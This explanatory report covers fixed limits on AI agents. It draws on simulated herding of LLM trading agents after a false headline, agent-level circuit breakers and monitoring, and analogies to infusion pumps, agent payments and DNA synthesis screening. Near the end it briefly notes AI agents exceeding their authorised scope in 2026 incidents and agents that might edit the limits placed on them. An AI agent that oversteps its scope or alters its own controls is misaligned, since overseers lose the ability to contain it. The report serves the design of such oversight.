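Wang and Saxena think the designs fall below the standard regulators set for other trading algorithms. This is a little harsh for the United States, where the market access rule places the duty to control risk on the broker, not on the customer's software. The European rules do place that duty on investment firms that trade by algorithm. Under either set of rules, an agent that stays within the broker's credit limit can still lose everything in the account.

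### Four hundred agents and one false headline

Herding is harder to control than the errors of a single agent because no individual order looks wrong. To measure the danger, Wang and Saxena first gave three LLMs 300 shares and asked for a decision in various market conditions. In some cases they added an unsourced headline saying the SEC was investigating the company. With the headline, models from DeepSeek and Google sold every time, and a model from OpenAI sold in 77 percent of cases. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of the shares.

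The researchers then built a simulated market in a single stock worth $100. Ordinary traders buy when the price falls below that value and sell when it rises above it. Each agent manages 300 shares and makes a decision every four minutes, at its own point in the cycle, following the choices measured in the first test. Ten minutes into the hour, the false headline appears. These are the results for agents that copy the DeepSeek model:

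| Agents in the market | Runs in which the price fell at least 5 percent |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2% |
| 150 | 30% |
| 200 | 92% |
| 300 or more | 100% |

With 400 agents, which together hold 120,000 shares, the price fell by an average of 9.6 percent. When a single seller sold the same number of shares over ten minutes, it fell by only 2.6 percent. The fall was larger with the agents because almost all of them sold within four minutes.

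These orders would not trigger a broker's pre-trade check. Each is for 300 shares, about $30,000, at the market price, and it reduces the customer's exposure. A check for duplicate orders doesn't help because each customer sends only one.

The price bands failed as well. Wang and Saxena added a version of limit up-limit down to the simulation, and the false headline triggered no pause in any of 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents. The bands followed the price down, as they do in a slower fall. If the price drops steadily from $100 to $92 in four minutes, the average over the last five minutes is $96.80. A 5 percent band around that average has its floor at $91.96, just below the price.

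The actual bands move in steps, so their floor would be slightly higher during such a fall. If the simulation leaves this out, a real pause is somewhat more likely than the simulation suggests. On the other hand, the simulated market is about as deep as the market for a thinly traded stock. Such a stock would normally be in Tier 2, where the band is 10 percent and the price could fall much further without a pause.

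Agents can also make a crash worse when nobody has planted false news. The DeepSeek model tended to sell when prices dropped sharply and its position was losing money. With 400 such agents, a simulated crash like the one in 2010 deepened from 9.2 to 17.3 percent. The OpenAI model did not react to price changes and did not deepen the fall. In a market with all three models, the fall was 12.8 percent, so mixing models reduced the problem but did not remove it.

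### Limits that stop the agent

Wang and Saxena then tested three fixed controls. One freezes new orders from agents for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within a minute. Another caps each agent's holding at 300 shares and stops it from trading once it has lost 3 percent. The third makes agents wait for a second source before they act on a headline. The table shows the average fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

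| Control | After the false headline | In a crash like that of 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Freeze after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Loss and position limits | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Second source | 0.1% | 17.3% |
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |

The freeze worked well in both cases. Like a broker's check, it depends only on the price, not on the news or the model's reasoning. Waiting for a second source works against a false headline, though it can fail if another outlet repeats the mistake. It doesn't help when the agents are reacting to prices.

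When an agent reaches its loss limit, the control has to stop it from trading but must not sell its shares. The researchers also tested stop-loss orders, which automatically sell a holding once its price reaches a set level. With these orders in place, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks. Each round of automatic sales lowered the price enough to trigger the next, much as portfolio insurance did in October 1987. A stop-loss may protect a single investor, but it is dangerous when hundreds of agents use the same trigger.

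A freeze could trap investors in a stock whose true value has fallen. Wang and Saxena tested this in a simulated market by cutting the stock's true value by 8 percent. Without controls, the agents pushed the price about 10 percent below the new value, and their owners did worse than investors who held the stock. With the freeze and the limits, the price settled close to the new value. But the simulation includes traders who know the stock's true value and keep buying, whereas many buyers left the market in May 2010.

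False alarms are another drawback. In an hour without any shock, the freeze stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 agents based on the Google model 2.4 times. A looser trigger reduced both figures.

The simulation probably overstates how easily agents would cause a crash. Its agents all hold the same stock and make decisions at the same four-minute intervals, and under those conditions 400 agents caused a crash in every run. When each agent had its own interval, between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13 percent of runs, though 600 still did in 97 percent. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents were enough to cause a crash. That is about 1 percent of the agentic accounts Robinhood reported, but those accounts can hold thousands of different stocks and may use different models. Herding on this scale would be most plausible in a small stock that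 had become popular with the agents' owners.

### The Bank of England's position

The Bank of England has been studying the same danger. In a letter of 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) rejected a parliamentary committee's description of the Bank's approach to AI as "wait and see". *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that the Bank was using simulations to test the risks and would focus on herding.

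Breeden went further on 30 June 2026, in a speech at a European Central Bank conference in Portugal. She said that regulators had not built their frameworks with autonomous agents in mind, and that relying on a human in the loop for every action was "unlikely to be realistic". Seers (2026) reported this as a change of position, after the authorities had insisted for years that the existing frameworks were sufficient.

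Whether human review is practical depends on the number of orders. An agent that takes four minutes to choose a trade is slow enough for its owner to read every order, and a private investor whose agent trades once a day could approve each one. A broker could not do this for all its customers. If 150,000 agents each placed one order a day and each order took one minute to review, the work would take 2,500 hours a day and require more than 300 full-time staff. Even an owner who approves every order would see only those from his own agent, and could not know that hundreds of other agents were about to sell.

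Breeden's most immediate concern for financial stability was AI's cyber capabilities. On trading, she focused on the risk that agents responding in the same way to the same prompts or triggers could amplify volatility when markets are already under stress, particularly if their objectives have drifted. She therefore wants regulators to ask whether the financial system can observe and contain the agents' behaviour, as well as whether each firm uses its models properly.

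The Bank is working on simulations with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Breeden said the work could also examine whether markets with AI agents are resilient enough, and whether designers could build public policy goals into the agents' objectives. It could also look at whether markets need guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

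Seers lists these guardrails among the measures under consideration, but in the speech Breeden raised them only as a question for research and did not propose a trigger or say who would control them. In the simulated market, the price recovered because traders other than the agents bought the stock when it was cheap. A halt of all trading would have stopped those buyers too. Stopping only the agents would be better, but it may not be possible to tell which orders are theirs.

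### Halting groups of agents

Two proposals from outside stock trading address that problem more directly. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes circuit breakers with several levels for a hypothetical controlled market in which AI agents trade services. A mild response would raise transaction costs or limit how often certain agents can act. The strongest would pause all non-essential agent activity.

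Reid and colleagues consider agents from different organisations on a shared platform. In one of their examples, many shopping agents switch to the same insurance or energy company after a small price cut. The company raises its price in response to the demand, and the agents all move to the next company. They suggest monitoring the whole population of agents, using circuit breakers to slow or pause them, and requiring a delay between an agent's decision and the transaction.

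| Question | Breakers in *Distributional AGI Safety* | Monitoring and breakers in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* | Delays in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | Volatility, a surge in transactions between agents, or one group taking over resources | Many agents switching or acting together | Nothing: the delay always applies |
| Who sees the signal? | Automated monitors and approved human overseers | Whoever runs the shared monitoring system | Providers and regulators have time to look |
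| Who has authority? | Human overseers and some automated systems | The platform, under rules its participants accept | The platform, through its rules |
| How does activity resume? | After someone has classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it | No stated procedure | Automatically, when the delay ends |

A signal based on how similarly agents behave could work sooner than one based on price. In the false-headline simulation, about 90 of the 400 agents would have sold within the first minute. But agents also sell together when bad news is true, so their agreement doesn't show that they are wrong. Neither proposal includes a threshold for too much agreement. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that even the thresholds for limiting a single agent are hard to set.

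Both proposals would hide some details of the controls so that agents can't exploit them. Secrecy might weaken the magnet effect, but it would be hard to combine with stock exchanges' public halt levels.

Detecting the signal is the hardest part on a stock exchange. In DeepMind's proposed market, every agent has a registered digital identity linked to a legal owner, and a tamper-proof log records its actions. A stock order, however, arrives under the broker's identifier, which doesn't show whether an AI model chose it. If the 400 agents were spread evenly across 20 brokers, each broker would see 20 sales totalling 6,000 shares, which might look like a few minutes of ordinary trading. Reid and colleagues describe this as a monitoring gap that no single organisation can close, and suggest that participants pool their data. Brokers would first have to mark the orders that come from agents, and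 they would miss orders from any agent that used a customer's ordinary login.

The authority to stop AI agents is less of a problem in stock trading than in many other settings, because exchanges and brokers can already block a participant. They could block a group of accounts if they knew which ones to choose. Reid and colleagues contrast a shared platform with the open internet, where no central body can order a shutdown across different organisations. An agent that trades both shares and cryptocurrency could therefore lose access to one market and keep trading in the other. Tomašev and colleagues note that stopping an agent isn't enough if it has passed work to other agents, so the overseer must be able to trace and stop those tasks too.

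The US stock market reopens 15 minutes after a Level 1 halt, whether or not anyone has explained the fall. Tomašev and colleagues would instead keep the restrictions until someone has classified the problem. This prevents a fault from starting again just because the time is up, but finding an explanation can take a long time. Knight Capital's staff spent most of 45 minutes looking for the cause of their system's fault. A long stop is easier to accept if it applies only to agents, because their owners can still trade by hand. The agents would also need to restart at different times, or they might all send the same orders again at once.

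If a compulsory delay makes every agent wait one minute, the 400 sales still arrive over four minutes, only one minute later. This helps if someone can see and cancel the waiting orders. Delays of different lengths would spread the sales out even if nobody were watching, and in the simulation, a wider spread of decision times greatly reduced crashes among 400 agents. The delays would cost an agent's owner money when the news was true, because people and ordinary algorithms could sell first.

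## Fixed limits on AI output outside finance

Stock markets have features that make a crude numerical limit unusually effective. Other fields where software might act without human approval lack some of these features, so a limit copied from trading may fail there even if the number is well chosen. The successes and failures of trading controls suggest seven conditions for an effective limit. These are inferences, and regulators do not apply them as a test.

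### Seven conditions that hold in trading

1. Every action passes one gate. Since the market access rule ended unfiltered access, an electronic order reaches an exchange only through a broker's checks. If some orders could go around the checks, a faulty algorithm might be connected to the unchecked route.
2. Harm tracks a few numbers in the order. A runaway algorithm does damage in proportion to the rate, size and price of its orders, so a ceiling on the total value is also a rough ceiling on the damage.
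3. A live reference value exists. A program can reject an order to buy at $2,000 because the current quote is $2. Without the quote, it has no reason to prefer one price to the other.
4. Errors can be partly undone or paid for. Exchanges cancel some clearly erroneous trades, and money can compensate for most of the rest. A limit can therefore be loose enough for ordinary business and still be acceptable if it sometimes misses a mistake.
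5. Stopping is cheap. An investor whose order fails a check usually loses a few minutes, so the program can reject doubtful orders without asking anyone.
6. A licensed firm with its own money at stake owns the limit. The regulator knows whom to charge, and the firm has a reason of its own to keep the limit tight, since a failure may cost it far more than a fine.
7. Improper intent is pursued afterwards. The checks don't look for manipulation, but the records identify the customer, and surveillance staff can take the time to study a pattern of trades.

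Trading does not fully meet all of these conditions. In June 2024, faulty price bands supplied a wrong reference value to every venue at once, and a dealer who can't sell a position can lose money when trading stops. The conditions also depend on one another. Regulators can wait until after a trade to judge manipulative intent mainly because the victims lose money, which a court can order someone to repay. Waiting is much harder to defend in a field where the victim might die.

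### Drug doses

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a programmed rate. *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* explains that early pumps accepted only a rate in millilitres per hour. At the end of the twentieth century, manufacturers introduced smart pumps, which have software that compares the programmed dose with a safe range.

This precedent is older than AI prescribing. Doctors chose the doses and nurses programmed the pumps, so the results are about using fixed limits to catch human mistakes. The results are still useful because the pump's software would apply the same limits to a dose chosen by an AI system.

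The limits come from a "drug library", which a hospital can adapt to its own practice. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)*, the plan for a study of infusion errors, describes separate limits for each drug and each part of the hospital. Each limit can be soft or hard, like the blocks at Citigroup.

The pump has to convert a dose into a rate of flow:

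rate in ml per hour = dose × patient's weight × 60 ÷ concentration

Suppose a doctor orders a hypothetical drug at 5 micrograms per kilogram per minute for a patient who weighs 70 kilograms. At a concentration of 1,000 micrograms per millilitre, the pump should run at 21 millilitres an hour. The hospital has set the soft limit at 12 micrograms per kilogram per minute and the hard limit at 25.

| What goes wrong | Dose the pump calculates | Dose the patient would get | Result |
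|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse types 50 instead of 5 | 50 | 50 | Hard limit rejects it |
| The nurse types 15 instead of 5 | 15 | 15 | Soft limit gives a warning |
| The nurse types 10 instead of 5 | 10 | 10 | No warning |
| The bag is twice as strong as the setting | 5 | 10 | No warning |
| The bag holds a different drug | 5 | None of the right drug | No warning |

The last two rows resemble Knight Capital's failure, in which the checks covered orders that were correct and the fault occurred at a later stage. The pump's calculation is right, but the liquid in the bag is not what the pump was programmed for.

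Studies differ widely on how much smart pumps help. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System*, a review of research up to 2019, cites one study in which infusion-related drug errors fell by 80 percent and another in which errors with basic infusions fell by 70 percent. In a third study, which covered two years in adult intensive care, the pumps prevented 1,136 errors, 74 of them among the most severe.

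The ECLIPSE plan cites a much less encouraging study, in which researchers checked infusions throughout a hospital that used ordinary pumps. They found 37 with the wrong rate and 14 with the wrong drug, and estimated that stand-alone smart pumps would have prevented only one of these errors.

Different ways of counting probably explain much of the gap. A pump's records show the errors it stopped, whereas a survey of running infusions also finds errors that no limit would catch. If a doctor orders 5 and the nurse enters 7, the dose is wrong but well inside the safe range. A stand-alone pump has no prescription to compare the dose with. Some hospitals link their pumps to electronic prescribing or barcodes, which can make that comparison possible. At Knight, checking child orders against the parent order would have served the same purpose.

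The number of errors also overstates the danger. *Implementation of Smart Infusion Pumps* reports that British and American hospitals have found error rates of up to about 60 percent, but that in recent studies at most 1.1 percent of the discrepancies and errors were potentially harmful. At that rate, a pump that stopped 1,000 errors at random would prevent about 11 that could have hurt someone. A well-placed limit should do better, since the largest overdoses are the most dangerous and the easiest to detect.

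Intensive care for newborns shows how hard it is to set the limit. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* examines 601 medication errors reported in one unit over two years, 21 of which involved a wrong infusion rate. Researchers used these cases to design 226 tests, some with rates 2, 5 or 10 times too high and others with the rates of two drugs mixed up. The imaginary patients weighed 1 and 3.5 kilograms, so a suitable rate for one could be several times too high for the other.

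Testing of this kind would have exposed Cowen's loose limit on order size. It also shows the trade-off in setting a limit. A limit at three times the usual rate catches the fivefold and tenfold errors but misses a doubled dose. A limit low enough to catch the doubled dose may also trigger a warning when a very sick baby needs more than usual. Even a perfect rate limit would have addressed only 3.5 percent of the errors reported in that unit.

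Nurses can also use a pump without its limits. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* found that between 11 and 16 percent of infusions ran in a basic mode that skips the safety software. Staff said this was because the software's library lacked many of the fluids they used. More alerts would not have solved this problem. The hospital was adding fluids to the library, which seems a better remedy than telling nurses to use the safety software.

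Smart pumps usually record the number and type of limits that staff override, so a hospital can calculate an override rate for each drug. But if nurses override 900 of 1,000 warnings, they may be ignoring the screen, or those 900 doses may have been right for the patients. These two problems need opposite remedies, and the hospital can tell which it has only by checking the patients' records.

Drug doses differ most sharply from trades in how safe it is to stop. A patient may depend on a drug to keep up their blood pressure, and a pump that cuts it off because a number looks wrong could do more harm than the error. A hard limit can safely refuse a new setting while the pump keeps running at the old one, but a patient who has just arrived has no old setting to fall back on.

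Soft limits would be nearly useless if an AI system programmed pumps directly, as with trading agents. A nurse who misreads a guideline may give a few patients a slightly excessive dose, but an AI system with the same misunderstanding could give one to every patient in the hospital who is on the drug, and each dose would be within the limits.

### Payments by AI agents

Payments are closer to stock orders. When an agent buys a train ticket or a set of market data, a program can check the amount and the payee before the money leaves. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) sets "bounded autonomy" as its goal, which means widening the range of payments and other actions that people can safely delegate without giving the software unlimited discretion.

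Such payments are only beginning to matter. Gong cites a 2024 survey that found 75 percent of British financial firms were using AI. Of the uses, 55 percent involved some automated decision-making, but only a small share were fully autonomous. Gong also describes x402, a system from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets software pay for online services in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value. Its uses include agents paying for access to data or to other programs.

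Small automatic payments raise the same problem as small stock orders. Suppose an agent pays 2 cents for each request to a data service, and a fault makes it send 100 requests a second. The agent then spends $2 a second, or $7,200 an hour. A $50 limit on each payment never triggers, but a $20 daily limit stops the agent after ten seconds because it applies to the running total.

Unlike a spending cap, a list of approved payees limits who can receive money, regardless of the amount. If an attacker persuades an agent to send $15 to someone who isn't on the list, the payment fails, even though it would stay under almost any cap. But the list also excludes the cheap new supplier that the customer might have hired the agent to find. Giving the agent more freedom to search therefore reduces the protection the list can provide.

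A signed mandate combines these terms with proof of who set them. The customer states what the agent may buy, for how much and until when, and signs the statement with a cryptographic key. If anyone changes the terms, the signature no longer matches. A payment program with the customer's public key can therefore check that the customer approved a ceiling of $600, and reject a bill for $900, without relying on the agent's account of what the customer said. The agent must not have the signing key, because it could then sign a new mandate itself.

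The mandate enforces only the conditions the customer specified as data. If a customer wants a quiet hotel in Lisbon for the second week of May but signs a mandate for "a hotel in Lisbon, up to $600", the agent can book a room above a nightclub in the first week. Adding the dates to the mandate would prevent a booking for the wrong week, but no payment field can ensure that the room is quiet, because quietness is a matter of judgment and price is a poor guide to it.

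Agents may also divide the work. Gong points out that an agent may rely on a model, a data supplier, a wallet operator and other agents, and that someone has to keep every important step within the original mandate. If the hotel agent hires two others and passes the $600 ceiling to each, they could spend $1,200 between them. Brokers faced the same problem when a customer traded on several exchanges, and the SEC's solution also works here. Either each agent gets a $300 ceiling, or both spend from one account that tracks the total.

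Whether anyone can recover a mistaken payment depends on how the agent paid. A bank or card company can often reverse a disputed payment or refund the customer, and it is a regulated firm with its own money at risk. On a public blockchain, where Gong expects much of the early experimenting, software can control an account directly, without a bank. The customer may then have nobody to ask for a refund, and a completed transfer is usually final unless the recipient agrees to send it back. The same cap of $20 a day therefore gives more protection when a bank or card company handles the payment, because that firm can correct mistakes that fall under the cap.

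Gong also wants records that show who authorised a payment, which limits applied and whether the seller delivered. A broker's checks have little need to cover delivery, because stock trades settle through a central system. But an agent can pay the right price to an approved seller and receive faulty data. A program can confirm that a file arrived, but it may take weeks to find out that the data are wrong.

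### Orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make synthetic DNA receive a genetic sequence as a text file and send back the molecule. Researchers use synthetic DNA for vaccines, crops and basic biology. A few sequences come from dangerous organisms or code for toxins, so many suppliers screen orders before making them. An AI system can produce a design, but someone still has to make the molecule, and ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* calls these suppliers one of the few chokepoints between a digital design and a biological capability.

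Orders can therefore be checked before they are filled, as in trading, but an order's length, quantity and price are almost no guide to its danger. Two customers may order sequences of the same length at the same price, one for a harmless enzyme and the other for part of a toxin, and a cap on length, quantity or spending would treat both orders the same way.

Screening works on the content instead. The supplier compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins and checks who the customer is. If there is a match, people take over. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* describes how one supplier, Gammack, looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the order.

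That is a filter for human review, and its designers have argued for years about how much to automate. American guidance in 2010 proposed a "Best Match" test, which flagged an order based on its single closest match in a database. Members of the main industry consortium had a person read all the matches, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. The guidance conceded the criticism of Best Match but said clear criteria for when a person should look further would be hard to write. A stock exchange's rule for erroneous trades can use a threshold of 3 percent, but nobody had an equivalent number for a gene.

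Later rules shifted the focus of screening from a sequence's origin towards its effects. *SynNA Guidance 2023*, from the US health department (HHS), recommended that screening expand to cover every sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity, as knowledge and methods improved. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, a 2024 federal framework planned to do this in two stages. Suppliers would first screen sequences of at least 200 nucleotides (the units of DNA) against lists of regulated agents. From October 2026 they would screen sequences of at least 50 nucleotides and also check for harmful functions, even when the sequence did not come from a listed organism.

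The change makes a program's task much harder. Checking whether a sequence matches an entry on a list is like checking whether a stock is on the list of halted securities, but determining what a sequence does is a scientific problem, and for many sequences nobody knows the answer. Eleven days before the second stage was due, Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance on how to apply it had not appeared.

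An executive order of May 2025 called for a new policy to replace the framework within 90 days. The White House issued that policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the terms. It was published by NTI, a non-profit group that works on nuclear and biological threats. The policy comes into full force in October 2027.

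| Who | What the November 2026 policy requires |
|---|---|
| Anyone with federal life-science funding | Buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, only from certified suppliers |
| Certified suppliers | Screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years |
| Makers of benchtop machines, which produce DNA inside a laboratory | Build the machine to refuse a job that an approved screening program has not authorised |
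| The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test the screening programs and the suppliers |

The benchtop rule puts the check inside the machine, as in an infusion pump. NIST's role is more unusual because it keeps one public list for all suppliers, whereas the SEC leaves each broker to choose its own limits, and loose ones can remain in place for years. A single list avoids that weakness and gives cautious suppliers something definite to follow, but an omission affects every supplier, much as a wrong price band affects every exchange. NIST's testing is therefore at least as important as its list, and NTI notes that NIST's duties depend on available funding.

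The penalties fall mainly on people who receive federal money. A violation can end a researcher's funding and bar them from further funding for up to five years, and it may count against their whole institution. The policy encourages screening for purchases made with private money but does not require it. The executive order had aimed to cover private research too, which the oversight framework paper puts at an estimated 25 percent of American work on human pathogens.

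Two bills in Congress would go further. The Senate's, S. 3741, would direct the Commerce Department to require screening of orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). NTI wants Congress to merge it with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and cover every supplier. Gammack also supports a legal duty. Suppliers that screen complain that a company that skips the check saves money and may win the order. They have a commercial interest in binding those that don't screen, but brokers that skipped checks had the same advantage until the market access rule removed it.

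Screening of nucleic acid orders is less complete outside the United States. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify, though some of the others may screen without saying so publicly. Zakaria and colleagues often attribute missing screening to governments that have not yet taken up the subject, rather than to opposition. China has about 34 percent of the world's suppliers, by ChinaTalk's count. The European Union proposed a biotechnology law with biosecurity safeguards in December 2025, but formal negotiations have barely begun, according to Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap*. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, are more hopeful, because foreign suppliers that want American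 customers may adopt American screening even if no law at home requires it.

A limit that stops most errors is less useful in DNA synthesis than in trading. If a credit limit had stopped 99.9 percent of Knight's loss, the firm would have lost $460,000 and easily survived. ChinaTalk notes that a DNA screening system that works 99.9 percent of the time can still fail catastrophically if the exception is a dangerous order. The release of a pathogen can't be undone, and no fine would cover the harm. The supplier also has to check intent before making the sequence, by asking who the customer is and what it is for.

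One of the seven conditions, that stopping does little harm, is easier to meet here than for drug doses because a laboratory can usually wait a few days for an order. Missing an order that should have been stopped is still harmful. Speed made human review impractical in stock trading, but here a person has time to read the flagged orders.

### Software changes

AI agents that change a company's software are hard to control with fixed limits. The company can cap an agent's changes per hour, restrict which files it may touch and limit how many servers receive a new version at first. These limits contain faults that spread gradually. Reid and colleagues also point out that programs can test much of an agent's code and that errors tend to surface quickly. But the size of a change is a poor measure of its danger, because one altered line can delete a customer database or switch off a security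 check. A cap on the number of changes would not have stopped Knight from moving the counter that Power Peg relied on.

### The three fields compared

The table applies the seven conditions to each field as it stands in late 2026. The entries for drug doses assume that an AI system sends the dose to a smart pump.

| Condition | Drug doses | Payments by agents | Synthetic DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gate | Mostly, but a basic mode skips the limits | Yes, if the agent has only one way to pay | At each supplier that screens, but many do not visibly do so |
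| Harm tracks a few numbers | Partly: the dose matters, but so do the drug and the patient | Mostly: the amount caps the direct loss | No: harm depends on what the sequence does |
| Live reference value | Partly: a standard range, plus the prescription if the systems are linked | For goods with a market price | No: a list of known dangers instead of a value |
| Errors undone or paid for | Sometimes, but injury may be permanent | Often through a bank or card company, seldom on a blockchain | No, if someone causes an outbreak |
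| Cheap to stop | Not when the patient depends on the drug | Usually | Usually |
| Licensed owner with money at stake | Largely: the hospital, which answers for the patient's care | A bank or card company, but perhaps nobody for a private wallet | Partly: certified suppliers, for buyers with federal funding |
| Intent pursued afterwards | Possible, though most errors are accidents | Yes, as with other fraud | Too late: the supplier must check first |

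Payments through a regulated firm are the most similar to trading, but moving the same payments to a private wallet removes two of the conditions. Drug doses partly meet several conditions, so a pump's limits are useful but need to be combined with a pharmacist's or nurse's judgment. DNA orders fail the conditions that concern harm, so a numerical cap on them would be nearly useless.

### Limits on quantity and harm in content

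The argument for fixed limits is that they work whatever the model is trying to do. A spending cap blocks the same payments whether the agent has misread its instructions, has been manipulated by an attacker, or is pursuing a goal that nobody gave it. The program enforcing the cap doesn't read the agent's reasons, so a persuasive reason can't change the result. A firm can also test the cap beforehand with a payment that should fail, which is much easier than testing how a model will behave in every situation.

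The objection to a cap is that it restricts only quantity, and an action within the limit can still do serious harm. A patient with an allergy can die from an ordinary dose of a drug, and an AI agent can publish its owner's private letters for $5. A system could also cause such harm deliberately without exceeding any limit.

Much of the disagreement comes down to whether harm per unit has a ceiling:

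greatest possible harm = units allowed × greatest harm per unit

If an agent can spend $10,000 on shares, without borrowing or selling short, the owner can't lose more than $10,000. Each dollar spent can lose at most one dollar, so a limit on spending also limits the loss. With a drug, the harm a given dose can do varies from patient to patient. With synthetic DNA, the harm a single order can do has no useful ceiling, so reducing the number of orders from 1,000 to 10 would not make the remaining ten safe.

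The objection is weaker where people can list the harmful content in advance. Brokers already block trades in halted or restricted securities at any size, and lists of approved payees or sequences of concern work the same way. Like limits on size, these limits on content are fixed, and a model's arguments can't change them. They fail when the harm comes from something nobody has listed or from a combination of permitted things. A person or another AI model then has to interpret the action, but the person may be slow or inattentive, and the other model may share the first one's blind spots.

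Defenders of fixed limits also have to show that the agent can't change them, because AI agents exceeded their authorised scope in incidents in 2026, including the one at Hugging Face that ChinaTalk mentions. The system that chooses a pump's doses must not be able to edit the pump's drug library. A payment cap should be kept at the bank or in a wallet whose settings the agent can't open. A DNA order should go through a screening program that the supplier runs and the customer's software can't alter.

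The organisation that deploys an agent can't always impose a fixed limit by itself. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, shared platforms with agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A hospital can lock the settings on its own pumps. A shop that accepts payments from other people's agents depends on the payment network's rules, and so would a group-wide halt like the one proposed for trading agents. A laboratory in a country without screening rules can order from a supplier that isn't required to screen orders, so a limit there would need a new law.
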